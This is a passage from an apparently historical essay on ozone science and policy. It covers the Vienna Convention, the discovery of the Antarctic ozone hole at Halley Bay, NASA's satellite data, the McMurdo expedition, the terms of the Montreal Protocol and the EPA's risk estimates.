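In his opening speech on 18 March, *Facing a Distant Threat*, the head of UNEP told delegates that depletion "is not yet upon us" and did not mention Antarctica (Tolba, 1985). He said that earlier environmental treaties had followed visible damage, such as vanishing species or polluted coasts, whereas this one addressed a problem that seemed far off. He also rejected the argument that industry could go on making CFCs because "no statistically significant depletion of total ozone has yet been recorded". He specified *total* ozone because the US National Academy of Sciences had already reported, in 1982, a loss at 35 to 40 kilometres.

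Tolba was wrong about depletion, though he had no way of knowing it. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, showed that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably. They had submitted the paper to *Nature* in December 1984. The journal accepted it no earlier than March 1985 and published it on 16 May, the date given in the British Antarctic Survey's *Tributes to ozone hole expert*. The convention therefore came nearly eight weeks before publication, but about three months after the manuscript went to the journal. Scientists had already measured the ozone loss, but the public did not know about it, and there is no sign that the delegates did.

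A few other people knew, or may have known, about the low Antarctic ozone. Farman recalled that the chemical company ICI, a CFC producer, rang him to object to the paper and had a copy "long before it was published". He also said his head of division had written to the Met Office, Britain's weather service, to argue against publication. Both recollections appear in Klimazwiebel's *Joseph Farman, 1930-2013* (2013), an obituary by Reiner Grundmann, who had interviewed him, but neither has a date. NASA researchers had also noticed very low Antarctic values in their satellite data. By December 1984 they trusted the values enough to submit an abstract for a conference the following August, according to the climate science blog RealClimate.

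So word could have reached Vienna, since NASA belonged to the government that led the push for controls and the European chemical industry's association had observers there. But no record shows that any delegate knew, and the behaviour of the Toronto Group suggests that its members did not. They badly needed evidence that the danger was real, yet when the American expert listed the latest reasons for concern in January, he cited model results and didn't mention measurements from Antarctica. The British environment minister William Waldegrave, whose department had led the country's delegation, didn't mention Antarctica either when he told Parliament on 28 March that the convention fitted a policy of "prevention rather than the cure of damage" (Hansard, 1985).

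An industry observer may have heard and said nothing, since anyone who opposed controls had good reason to keep quiet. But if opponents of controls kept the news secret, it could not have persuaded the other delegates to vote for more talks.

Several accounts nonetheless get the order wrong. The official handbook on the convention, United Nations (2018), presents the discoveries of 1974 and 1985 as the catalysts for international action and places the convention after them. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, also counts the ozone hole among the catalysts of a response that it traces back to 1977. It places the American aerosol ban, which dates from 1978, after the hole's discovery. The British Antarctic Survey credits its scientists' results with initiating the Montreal Protocol. Those results may have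 changed what governments agreed to in 1987, but work on a protocol was under way before the scientists published them.

### An empty treaty or necessary groundwork

UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40* describes the convention as the first agreement in principle among nations to deal with a worldwide environmental threat before people felt its effects. The dates support this if "before" means before the delegates knew of any effects. "In principle" matters as much, because governments had to give up almost nothing under the agreement.

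Those who consider the convention hollow can point out that after three years of talks, governments could not agree even on limits for spray cans, for which cheap substitutes existed. Only twenty countries signed at the time, and most were slow to ratify. The convention entered into force on 22 September 1988, according to the treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990). By then the Montreal Protocol had been signed for a year, so the convention bound nobody while governments were negotiating the protocol. Patrick Szell, a British member of the drafting committee in Vienna, later classed it among "treaties of mild substance".

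Szell was speaking at a tenth-anniversary workshop where others gave the convention much more credit. In UNEP's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on the Ozone Treaties* (1995), Tolba lists three achievements: governments had acted before there was proof, research had increased, and UNEP had received its mandate to continue work on a protocol. Benedick thought the convention's greatest contribution was the scientific attention it stimulated, without which the world would have learned of the threat too late.

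Benedick's claim is hard to reconcile with the dates. The British team had submitted its findings three months before the conference, and NASA's satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. The convention may have encouraged later research and helped scientists from rival countries agree on the data, but scientists did not need it to find the ozone hole.

The mandate is a better argument, because the resolution meant negotiators did not have to persuade governments to reopen talks after the failure in Vienna. It gave them a date to work towards and a workshop where the two sides could compare their assumptions before negotiating again. The convention had also settled much of the legal framework, including regular conferences and a procedure for adding protocols. These arrangements would have been useful even if no one had discovered an ozone hole, and they probably saved time after the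 discovery.

But agreeing to keep negotiating requires far less of governments than agreeing to cut production, so it is much weaker evidence that they will make sacrifices for a danger they have not yet seen. In March 1985 the only proposed cut in total CFC use was 20 per cent, and a state could avoid it by choosing one of the other three options. Two and a half years later, governments agreed to cut CFCs by half. The resolution helps to explain why they were negotiating in 1987, but not why they accepted a much larger cut.

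## The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey made the ozone hole public in a paper in May 1985. They had found that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Scientists had expected a loss of about 1 per cent a decade.

### Nearly thirty years of readings at Halley Bay

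Halley Bay lies on the Atlantic side of Antarctica, about 1,600 kilometres from the South Pole. Britain set up the station for the International Geophysical Year of 1957, a worldwide research programme, and its observers kept measuring ozone afterwards. They used a Dobson spectrophotometer, a ground-based instrument that compares sunlight at pairs of ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one wavelength in each pair much more strongly than the other, so the difference shows how much ozone the light has passed through. Some popular accounts wrongly say the Halley measurements came from balloons, which carried ozone instruments at other Antarctic stations.

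Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units correspond to one millimetre of pure ozone at ground level. The October average at Halley fell from roughly 300 units in the 1960s to about 200 by 1984. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* puts the layer in 1984 at about two-thirds of its earlier thickness, while Stolarski, in *History of the study of atmospheric ozone*, gives a decline of 40 per cent. Ozone varied a good deal from one October to the next, so the size of the decline depends on which years and readings one compares.

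The Survey's staff took several years to believe the ozone decline was real. In the American Institute of Physics interview *Jon Shanklin* (1999), Shanklin says he was working through a backlog of readings when he decided to compare recent years with earlier ones for a public open day. He thought the worry about spray cans was nonsense and expected the comparison to reassure people, but the October values were low.

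Farman replied that October was a bad month to judge by. The polar stratosphere warms suddenly at some point each spring, and an early or late warming can make ozone unusually high or low in any one October. Researchers at the Survey had earlier chosen the southern autumn, when ozone varies least from day to day, as the best time to look for a change, and the autumn readings showed none.

But the October values kept falling, and in November 1984 Shanklin wrote a draft that persuaded his colleagues. They had good grounds for ruling out a faulty instrument. In the southern summer of 1981–82, Shanklin had taken a new spectrophotometer to Halley and run it beside the old one for two weeks, and their readings agreed. Any error would also have had to appear each October and disappear by March, but regular tests with standard lamps showed no seasonal drift, and the observers changed every two years.

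Farman and colleagues also proposed a chemical cause, because the circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed. They suggested that the extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere uniquely sensitive to growing amounts of chlorine. Their paper included a graph of falling ozone and rising CFCs, and Shanklin told his interviewer that they had adjusted the axes to make the two match. The graph showed only that both had changed over the same years, and other things had changed too. They were right about the role of chlorine and the cold, but later research established different reactions from the ones they proposed, and their paper did not prove that CFCs were responsible.

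### Earlier signs at Syowa

Shigeru Chubachi measured ozone at Japan's Syowa station from February 1982 to January 1983. He used sunlight in summer and moonlight in winter, and sent up 49 balloons. Bhartia and McPeters acknowledge in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that he reported unusually low values at a conference before the British did, but few people there took notice. According to a reader's comment on RealClimate, other scientists at the conference told him to check his instrument's calibration.

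Chubachi had measured the hole without presenting it as something new. In the abstract of *Preliminary result of ozone observations at Syowa Station* (1984), he highlighted a sudden increase on 28 October 1982, when ozone rose from 240 to 380 units within 34 hours as the stratosphere warmed. A single year of readings could not show a decline, and Shanklin considers the longer Syowa record too patchy to have established whether ozone was declining.

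### Did NASA's software throw the readings away?

According to a popular story, NASA would have discovered the hole first if the software for its Nimbus-7 satellite had not discarded the low readings as errors. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim kept hearing this from colleagues who could not supply any facts, so he asked NASA. He printed the reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990).

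McPeters said the story that the software had discarded low ozone readings came from a colleague's wrong answer in a television interview. The software marked readings under 180 Dobson units as suspect but kept them. The threshold was sensible because nobody had ever reported a reliable value that low, and one instrument on the satellite made about 50 million measurements a year, some of which were bound to be faulty.

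In mid-1984 the team processed the data for October 1983 and noticed a sudden jump in the number of marked readings. To check whether the satellite was at fault, they compared its data with the only ground measurements they had, from the South Pole. These showed a normal 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The South Pole observers had used the wrong wavelengths, but nobody at NASA knew that. The team did not trust its data enough to submit its conference abstract of December 1984 until the South Pole readings for October 1984 agreed with the satellite.

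The October satellite values for latitudes 70° to 80° south fit this account. Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, list them in Dobson units:

| Year | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 240 | 306 |
| 1971 | 249 | 334 |
| 1972 | 237 | 337 |
| 1979 | 235 | 333 |
| 1980 | 212 | 270 |
| 1981 | 206 | 266 |
| 1982 | 186 | 283 |
| 1983 | 166 | 245 |
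| 1984 | 162 | 240 |

The lowest value stayed above 180 until 1983, so the software had little reason to mark Antarctic readings before then.

In an oral history quoted by a commenter on RealClimate, Farman complains that the software was marking about 70 per cent of the October data while nobody looked, though he grants that NASA never deleted anything. The December 1984 abstract shows he was wrong that nobody looked. But the table supports part of his complaint. The average fell by 63 units between 1979 and 1980, and a check for impossibly low readings could not catch a large drop to values that were still possible.

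NASA had some excuse for missing that drop. The satellite's ultraviolet instruments deteriorated within a year of launch, the team did not find a way to correct the total-ozone record until about 1983, and processing ran nearly nine months behind. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops centre to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values at Halley, but Wallops worked with balloons and rockets. The satellite team was at Goddard, another NASA centre, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone passed the question on. The Survey also had not sent its Halley data to the world archive in Canada, where NASA would have looked.

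The incorrect readings from the South Pole may have mattered more than any of this. If they had been correct, NASA could have announced the ozone loss in the second half of 1984, before the delegates met in Vienna.

The NASA team showed its first map at a conference in Prague in August 1985. The map covered 1 October 1983 and showed ozone loss across the continent. By 3 October, the hole had reached the tip of South America. Rowland obtained a copy of the map and passed it to the *New York Times*, which published it on 7 November 1985 in an article that introduced the public to the word "hole". In August 1986 NASA scientists published the full satellite record in *Nature*. It matched the low values at Halley, where a different kind of instrument had independently recorded the same decline from the ground.

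### Why nobody expected it

*The Antarctic ozone hole*, in Physics Today, called the loss "unexpected in every sense". Researchers had been looking for slow ozone thinning near 40 kilometres and did not expect it to show up in total ozone for at least another ten years. At Halley, total ozone had fallen by a third or more, but only in one season of the year, and most of the loss was below 20 kilometres.

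The models failed to predict the ozone hole partly because they did not represent polar conditions. The calculations that Farman and colleagues criticised treated the atmosphere as a single column of air at 30° north, roughly the latitude of Cairo, where there is no polar winter, yet people often took the results as valid for the whole world. The models also included only reactions between gases, because the stratosphere is so dry that clouds rarely form there.

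### Three rival explanations

By late 1986 scientists were considering three explanations, each of which predicted a different mixture of gases inside the hole.

The first explanation was a change in air movement. Air over Antarctica normally sinks in spring and brings ozone down from higher up. If it had begun to rise instead, it would carry up air from the lower atmosphere, which contains little ozone, and ozone levels would fall without anything destroying it. If so, the hole should be rich in gases that come from the ground, such as nitrous oxide, and its chlorine chemistry should look normal.

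Weather records gave this idea some support. NOAA's *Science Introduction*, an extract from NASA's plan for research flights in 1987, notes that October ozone at Halley had tended to be low in years when the southern oceans were warm. The correlation was strong (−0.74 from 1957 to 1985), though nobody could explain how the sea would affect ozone. Winds around Antarctica had also changed, which weakens the British team's argument that the circulation had stayed the same. Several groups had found that ozone and stratospheric temperature rose and fell together, but this could not settle the question, because ozone loss can itself cool the air.

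Linwood Callis of NASA and Murali Natarajan attributed the ozone hole to solar activity, which they said had been among the most intense in centuries in 1979–80 (Schwarzschild 1986, *Ozone Hole Attributed to Solar Maximum*). An active Sun produces extra nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, and if these sank into the polar stratosphere they would destroy ozone there. The theory fit the sharp drop in the satellite average between 1979 and 1980, but ozone kept falling until 1985, when the Sun had been growing quieter for years. If the theory were right, the hole would contain unusually large amounts of nitrogen oxides.

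The remaining explanation was chlorine from CFCs, activated by clouds of ice and acid and helped by bromine from related chemicals. Susan Solomon, a chemist at NOAA, published one version in 1986 with Rowland and two others. Groups led by Michael McElroy and Paul Crutzen published variants that year. They disagreed about which reactions mattered most, but all expected the lower stratosphere to contain far more chlorine monoxide (ClO) than usual and very little nitrogen dioxide.

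### How ice clouds turn chlorine against ozone

Most of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere is normally harmless. It is locked up in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Chlorine nitrate forms when chlorine monoxide meets nitrogen dioxide, so nitrogen dioxide ordinarily keeps the destruction in check. Solomon (1999) treats this division of chlorine between inert and active forms as the key to the whole subject. Over Antarctica, several steps shift the balance:

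1. During the polar night, strong winds cut the Antarctic air off from warmer air to the north. It cools to about −80°C or below, and clouds form even though the air is very dry.
2. On the surface of the cloud particles, the two inert compounds react with each other: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃. The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes, while the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particle.
3. When the Sun returns at the end of winter, its light splits the chlorine gas into single atoms: Cl₂ + light → 2 Cl.
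4. Each atom attacks an ozone molecule, as in the 1974 cycle, and becomes chlorine monoxide.
5. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide join to make Cl₂O₂, and sunlight breaks this up into two chlorine atoms and ordinary oxygen. The atoms go back to step 4.

Each time the last two steps repeat, they convert two ozone molecules into three ordinary oxygen molecules, without the single oxygen atoms that the 1974 cycle needs. Chlorine monoxide can also react with bromine monoxide (BrO), releasing a chlorine atom and a bromine atom that can destroy more ozone.

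The clouds also prolong ozone destruction by taking up nitrogen. According to WMO (2013), the World Meteorological Organization's Antarctic bulletin, some particles grow large enough to fall out of the stratosphere, carrying their nitric acid with them. Little nitrogen dioxide is then left to turn chlorine monoxide back into chlorine nitrate, so the destruction continues into the spring. It ends when the air warms, the clouds disappear and ozone-rich air flows in from outside. Such a warming probably caused the jump that Chubachi recorded in October 1982.

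The ozone hole forms over Antarctica in spring because polar stratospheric clouds need extreme cold and the reactions that then destroy ozone need sunlight. Antarctica has both for only a few weeks each year. The Arctic stratosphere is warmer, so these clouds form there less reliably.

### The expedition to McMurdo

In 1986 scientists had theories about the ozone hole but too few measurements to test them. The US National Science Foundation therefore sent 18 scientists from four institutions, led by Solomon, to McMurdo Station, on the opposite side of Antarctica from Halley. They worked there from August to November, at first with only a few hours of sunlight a day. Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ7. Expedition to Antarctic* describes balloon launches in fierce winds at −45°C.

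A team from the University of Wyoming launched 33 balloons between 25 August and 6 November and found that the ozone disappeared mainly during September, at altitudes between about 10 and 22 kilometres. Particle measurements from some of the same flights showed no sign that rising air was responsible. A team from the State University of New York at Stony Brook found stronger evidence against rising air. Their instrument, which detected faint microwave signals from gases overhead, measured extremely little nitrous oxide. Air that had recently risen from the lower atmosphere would have contained a lot of it, so the air in the hole had probably sunk from above.

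The solar theory of Callis and Natarajan also conflicted with measurements. It required a surplus of nitrogen oxides, but Solomon's NOAA team, which analysed visible light from the sky, found very little nitrogen dioxide.

The Stony Brook team found 50 to 100 times as much chlorine monoxide at an altitude of about 20 kilometres as standard models allowed. The NOAA team found about 50 times the expected amount of chlorine dioxide, which forms when chlorine monoxide reacts with bromine monoxide. (*Susan Solomon*, a later NOAA profile, gives a figure of about 100 times.) The teams used different methods, and both gases were far more abundant than normal chlorine chemistry could explain.

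The scientists announced their first findings in October, over a satellite telephone link to Washington. The Press' *Scientists seek cause of ozone hole* (1986) reported that they had strong evidence against two of the theories and suspected that a chemical process was "fundamentally responsible", but had not identified the cause. Solomon was still cautious in *The National Ozone Expedition, 1986*, written for an American Antarctic journal's 1987 review. She wrote that the expedition's findings strongly suggested that the chemistry of man-made chlorine and bromine compounds "probably plays an important role" in the hole, but that the question was far from resolved. She asked for more work on the clouds and for measurements earlier in the winter.

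She had reason to be careful. In the next article in the same journal, the Stony Brook team said its instrument could not measure how chlorine monoxide varied with height between 14 and 18 kilometres, where most of the ozone was disappearing. Nobody had measured chlorine monoxide and ozone side by side inside the hole until research aircraft did so in 1987. The first expedition may already have collected all the key data needed to blame chlorine, as the chemists' magazine C&EN judged in 1988, but according to the same article, other scientists were still insisting in 1987 that natural air movements could explain at least part of the hole.

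When formal treaty negotiations opened in December 1986, the loss of ozone over Antarctica was beyond serious doubt, and CFCs were the most likely cause, though this was unproven. Researchers also did not know how far the danger extended. When the National Science Foundation announced the expedition in June 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* reported that the hole might be an early warning for the entire planet or purely local. Few people lived beneath the hole, and nobody had measured any harm to human health from the ozone loss.

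## What was known when the Montreal Protocol was signed

Talks on limiting CFCs resumed in Geneva on 1 December 1986, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol nine and a half months later.

### From Geneva to Montreal

The United States proposed that all countries freeze CFC production at the 1986 level and then cut it by 95 per cent over 10 to 15 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*. That was far more than most other governments would accept. After the second session, the Austrian diplomat Winfried Lang, who chaired the talks, drafted an article on control measures that left the main numbers open. It included a freeze followed by a cut of between 10 and 50 per cent, but even these figures were only illustrative, according to a footnote.

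The main dates were:

- 1 December 1986: talks resume in Geneva
- February 1987: second session, in Vienna
- 9–10 April: scientists compare their ozone models in Würzburg, West Germany
- 27–30 April: third session, in Geneva
- late June: further talks, for which Washington plans to settle its final positions
- 15 July: UNEP issues the seventh draft
- 14–16 September: diplomatic conference in Montreal

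Much of the treaty was still undecided in mid-1987. In *Stratospheric Ozone Status*, a White House memo of 12 May, Bledsoe (1987) noted that American agencies disagreed on parts of it. Two months later, delegates had not agreed which chemicals the treaty would cover. The title of UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) had separate square brackets around "Chlorofluorocarbons" and "and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances", which usually mark disputed wording in a draft treaty.

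### What governments agreed

The final text covered two groups of chemicals, five CFCs (CFC-11, -12, -113, -114 and -115) and three halons, which are bromine compounds used mostly in fire extinguishers. Each country had to keep its production and its consumption below a share of their 1986 levels. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. The dates below assume that the protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, as planned.

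| From | Limit, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| July 1989 | CFCs: no increase |
| Early 1992 | Halons: no increase |
| July 1993 | CFCs: 80 per cent |
| July 1998 | CFCs: 50 per cent |

The limits applied to each group as a whole. A country multiplied the tonnage of each chemical by its estimated power to destroy ozone and added up the results. CFC-11 counted as 1, CFC-113 as 0.8 and halon-1301 as 10. A government could therefore let its electronics industry keep using CFC-113 if it made larger cuts in CFC-12, but it could not use cuts in one group to meet the limit on the other.

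The original treaty text, in UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), has several exceptions. Producers could exceed the production limits by 10 per cent of the 1986 level, or 15 per cent after 1998, to supply developing countries or to let firms in different countries concentrate production in fewer plants. A country could add to its 1986 baseline the output of CFC factories that were already under construction and had been written into its laws before 1987. This suited the Soviet Union, which had such plants in its five-year plan. The parties could also cancel the cut to 50 per cent, but only if two-thirds of them, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, agreed.

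Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay every limit by ten years if they stayed below that level in the meantime.

The trade rules put countries that did not join at a disadvantage. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-members, and any other member's exports to non-members counted as its own consumption. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, so that they could stop importing those as well. They would later consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which could have covered many electronics.

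Governments also agreed to review the limits against new evidence in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review. The parties could then adopt deeper cuts in the listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority represented at least half of all consumption. The decision bound every party, including those that had voted against it, and took effect six months after formal notice, without every parliament having to ratify the treaty again.

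The Protocol's preamble describes the controls as "precautionary measures" with the "ultimate objective" of eliminating ozone-depleting substances, depending on how scientific knowledge developed. It states that emissions of these substances "can" deplete ozone in a way "likely" to have adverse effects. It does not mention Antarctica or state that anyone had observed ozone loss.

### How many countries signed

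Sources disagree on the number of signatories, mostly because they count different things. Fifty-five states and the European Economic Community took part in the conference. Overheid.nl's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 24 states and the Community as signing on 16 September 1987. Another 21 states signed over the following year, bringing the total to 46. Some accounts give that figure for the first day. The Soviet Union did not sign until 29 December 1987.

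### The state of the evidence on 16 September 1987

The first two of the six stages of evidence were secure. Thirteen years of research had supported the theory that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone. Measurements showed that atmospheric CFC-11 and CFC-12 were increasing by 5 per cent a year and CFC-113 by 10 per cent.

Evidence for stage three, observed ozone loss, varied by region. Over Antarctica the spring loss was large, and several kinds of instrument had confirmed it. Elsewhere the standard reference was *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, an assessment that NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies had published in 1986. It found that ozone at around 40 kilometres had fallen by 0.2 to 0.3 per cent a year during the 1970s, but that an increase in the lower atmosphere had offset this, so the total overhead had not measurably changed. One analysis it cited put the change in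 total ozone between 1970 and 1983 at −0.003 ± 1.2 per cent per decade.

There were hints that this was out of date. Ground stations suggested that total ozone had dropped by 3 to 5 per cent within about six years, and preliminary data from the Nimbus-7 satellite pointed to a similar decline. EPA (1987) described both findings in the proposed rule that would put the protocol into American law, but declined to use them until scientists had finished checking them. This caution was justified at least for the satellite data, because a panel of experts later found that the instrument had drifted too much to confirm a loss of that size. The panel did establish a smaller loss in March 1988. When the protocol was signed, nobody had shown a significant loss of total ozone over the latitudes where most people live.

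Stage four, attribution, was incomplete. The measurements from McMurdo strongly suggested that chlorine was involved, but research aircraft were still flying into the hole while the delegates met. According to a later UNEP assessment, the finding that man-made chlorine and bromine were primarily responsible for the hole came after the protocol was signed.

There was no evidence of the last two stages. No instrument had recorded a rise in UV-B that anyone could trace to ozone loss, and no study had found that such a rise had injured people, animals or plants.

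The EPA knew about the Antarctic ozone hole and still regarded the treaty as preventive. Its proposed rule, published in December 1987, calls the protocol an agreement to "take action in advance to prevent significant environmental damage from occurring". Two pages later, it reports that spring ozone over Antarctica had declined by about 40 per cent since the late 1970s. The two statements are consistent only if the hole did not count as environmental damage, or if CFCs might not have contributed to it.

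### What the models predicted

Because the treaty concerned the future, governments relied heavily on forecasts. The best-known forecast in the 1985 assessment was that the world would lose about 9 per cent of its ozone by the second half of the twenty-first century if industry kept releasing CFC-11 and CFC-12 at the 1980 rate, with greater losses far from the equator. This was close to the Academy's 1976 estimate, although estimates had risen and fallen in between.

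But few people expected emissions to stay constant. The EPA assumed that without new controls the use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 would grow by about 2.7 per cent a year, and its model then predicted an ozone loss of 3.9 per cent by 2025 and 39.9 per cent by 2075. With growth of 1.2 per cent a year, the predicted loss for 2075 was 7 per cent, and with growth of 3.8 per cent it was more than 50 per cent. So the forecast depended far more on guesses about the market for refrigerators and solvents than on chemistry.

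The American delegation presented an analysis of this kind at the second negotiating session. It came from a single simplified model, and the other delegations could not check it. UNEP therefore brought seven scientists from four countries to Würzburg in April 1987 to run the same scenarios through five models. UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987) reports the results.

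Models projected an ozone loss of between 6.1 and 10.2 per cent by 2050 under a freeze on CFC-11 and CFC-12 alone, covering four-fifths of the developed world's production. If the whole world froze its emissions of all the main CFCs and halons at 1990 levels, the projected loss would stay below 2 per cent. The outcome therefore depended heavily on which chemicals the treaty covered and which countries joined. CFC-113 was growing so fast that chlorine would have kept rising significantly under a treaty limited to CFC-11 and CFC-12.

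Every control strategy the group examined, including a 50 per cent cut, still led to some loss of ozone. The emission figures behind the scenarios help explain why. If developed countries halved their use but a fifth of them did not comply, world emissions of CFC-11 would rise from 298,000 tonnes in 1985 to about 844,000 tonnes in 2050. If all of them complied, emissions would still reach 657,000 tonnes. Nearly all of the growth came from assuming that developing countries would increase their use to half a kilogram per person, which the scientists considered perhaps the most questionable assumption of all. Governments later adopted a stricter limit of 0.3 kilograms per person for these countries, and after ten years the cuts would apply to them too.

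The scientists in Würzburg acknowledged that the agreement among the five models proved little. The models treated chemistry and radiation in similar ways, so one mistake could affect them all, and none had been adequately tested against the real atmosphere. They did share a mistake, since none could reproduce the ozone hole. The group warned that "unexpected and unexplained changes" might occur and suggested that the protocol might need a way to respond quickly, which the reviews and voting rule in the final text provided.

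A cut of 50 per cent was also well short of what was needed to stop CFCs from accumulating. The EPA calculated that, because the gases last so long, the world would have to reduce its emissions of CFC-11 or CFC-12 by about 85 per cent just to hold their concentrations steady. The evidence the negotiators were using therefore indicated that the treaty would slow the rise in chlorine but not end it.

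### The EPA's estimate of skin cancers

The most influential American document on the effects of ozone loss was the risk assessment that the EPA finished in 1987. The agency reprinted its findings the next year in EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988). It worked by linking four calculations:

1. how much of each gas industry and nature would release up to 2075
2. how much ozone would then be lost
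3. how much more UV-B would reach the ground
4. how many more people would develop skin cancer or cataracts

For the first, the agency used a range of scenarios, from an 80 per cent cut in worldwide CFC use by 2010 to growth of 5 per cent a year until 2050. It did not try to pick the most likely one. For the second, it used a simplified version of a model that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air.

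The fourth step rested on studies of people and animals exposed to ordinary sunlight. These studies implied that a 1 per cent rise in UV-B would cause 1 to 3 per cent more cases of the two common skin cancers, which kill about one patient in a hundred. Cases of melanoma, which is rarer and much deadlier, would increase by 0.5 to 1 per cent. The United States had more than 400,000 new cases of the common cancers each year, so a lasting 1 per cent rise in UV-B would eventually add about 4,000 to 12,000 cases a year. A 1 per cent loss of ozone would add somewhat more, because it would raise UV-B by more than 1 per cent.

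The results varied widely between scenarios. In the worst, more than 200 million additional Americans among those then alive or born by 2075 would develop skin cancer. In the best, ozone would increase slightly, because carbon dioxide and methane counteract some of the loss, and there would be about 6.5 million fewer cases. The change in deaths would be 1.5 to 2 per cent of the change in cases, or roughly 3 to 4 million additional deaths in the worst scenario. Most of the people affected had not been born yet. The statistical uncertainty alone was about 50 per cent in either direction.

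These estimates are easily confused with those in the later analysis of August 1988, which accompanied the final American rule. Using one central forecast, that analysis estimated that without controls on CFCs there would be nearly 178 million additional cases of the common skin cancers, more than 890,000 of melanoma and about 3.7 million deaths. It estimated that a treaty like Montreal would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion. A freeze on CFCs alone would have achieved over 90 per cent of those benefits, but the benefits of the further cuts were still many times their cost.

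Officials took the 1987 assessment seriously. Based on the EPA's work, *Stratospheric Ozone* (20 May 1987), written for the Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet-level group that advised President Reagan, called the costs of inaction "potentially enormous."

All these cancers were forecasts. Doctors knew that UV-B causes skin cancer because sunlight already caused hundreds of thousands of cases a year, but they could not attribute any case to ozone loss.

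### Why the EPA left out the ozone hole

The risk assessment described the ozone hole but excluded it from the calculations for two reasons. There were not enough data to say whether chlorine and bromine had caused the hole, and even if they had, conditions over Antarctica were so unusual that one could not assume similar losses elsewhere.

The agency kept to this position in its proposed rule of December 1987, three months after the signing. By then, early results from the research aircraft had supported those from McMurdo. The agency wrote that the scientific issues raised by the hole "cannot yet serve as a guide for policy decisions". For its calculations, it had "de facto assumed that the ozone hole is not related to CFCs and halons". It promised to revise the assessment if new information justified doing so, and asked the public to comment on the decision.

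The EPA made this assumption only for its calculations. It did not rule out CFCs as a cause of the hole, and its risk assessment acknowledged that the hole suggested that some influence on ozone was missing from the models. The agency based its case on the science it could defend in detail. The Clean Air Act allowed this because it lets the agency regulate anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, without proof that ozone is already disappearing. Congress wrote that provision in 1977, before anyone had observed ozone loss.

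Leaving out the ozone hole probably made the forecasts of ozone loss too low, since the missing chemistry destroys ozone faster than anything in the models. It also means that the official American case for the treaty was based on theory. The EPA's documents can't show whether the people who made the decision also disregarded the hole.

### The meters that showed no rise in UV-B

The only long record of UV-B in the United States came from a network of Robertson–Berger meters, devices that add up the radiation most likely to cause sunburn. In February 1988, five months after the signing, Joseph Scotto of the National Cancer Institute and four colleagues published the readings from eight stations in *Science*. No station showed an increase between 1974 and 1985, and on average the readings fell by about 0.7 per cent a year.

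Critics of the treaty took this as evidence that the danger was imaginary. Scotto and his colleagues concluded only that clouds, haze and pollution in the lower atmosphere might block more UV-B than scientists had supposed. Many of the meters stood at airports near cities, where local pollution added ozone and soot to the air. Measurements at the Jungfraujoch, a Swiss station 3,576 metres up in the Alps and above most of the pollution, supported this explanation. Mario Blumthaler and Walter Ambach used the same type of meter there and found that UV-B rose by about 1 per cent a year between 1981 and 1989.

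The other explanation was that the American meters had drifted. They responded to a broad band of wavelengths, including some that ozone hardly absorbs, and their readings varied with temperature. A 1 per cent loss of ozone would have raised the reading by only about 1 per cent, and according to the models, the world had not yet lost even that much. To detect such a change over eleven years, the operators would have had to keep every meter stable to within a fraction of a per cent a year. Elizabeth Weatherhead and colleagues reviewed the network's calibration records in 1997, but the records were too incomplete to confirm that the operators had done so.

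The drift explanation seems the stronger of the two, because it casts doubt on whether UV-B declined at all, not just on what the decline meant. But even if the meters drifted, the record is not evidence of a rise. The meters could not show whether UV-B had changed by the small amount then in question. It was therefore accurate to write in 1987 that no increase had been observed, but an overstatement to write that UV-B had been shown not to increase.

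UV-B under the ozone hole must have risen sharply each spring, since a third or more of the ozone was gone, but nobody was recording it continuously. The National Science Foundation set up its first Antarctic instruments to do so in 1988.

### What researchers measured later

James Kerr and Thomas McElroy of Canada's environment ministry produced the first widely accepted evidence of rising ultraviolet radiation in a populated area. They began measuring sunlight in Toronto in 1989 with an instrument that recorded each wavelength separately. They reported in *Science* in November 1993 that radiation near 300 nanometres, which ozone absorbs strongly, had increased by 35 per cent a year in winter and 7 per cent a year in summer. Radiation between 320 and 325 nanometres, which ozone barely absorbs, had not changed. Thinner cloud or cleaner air would have increased radiation in both ranges, so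 the difference suggested that ozone loss was the cause.

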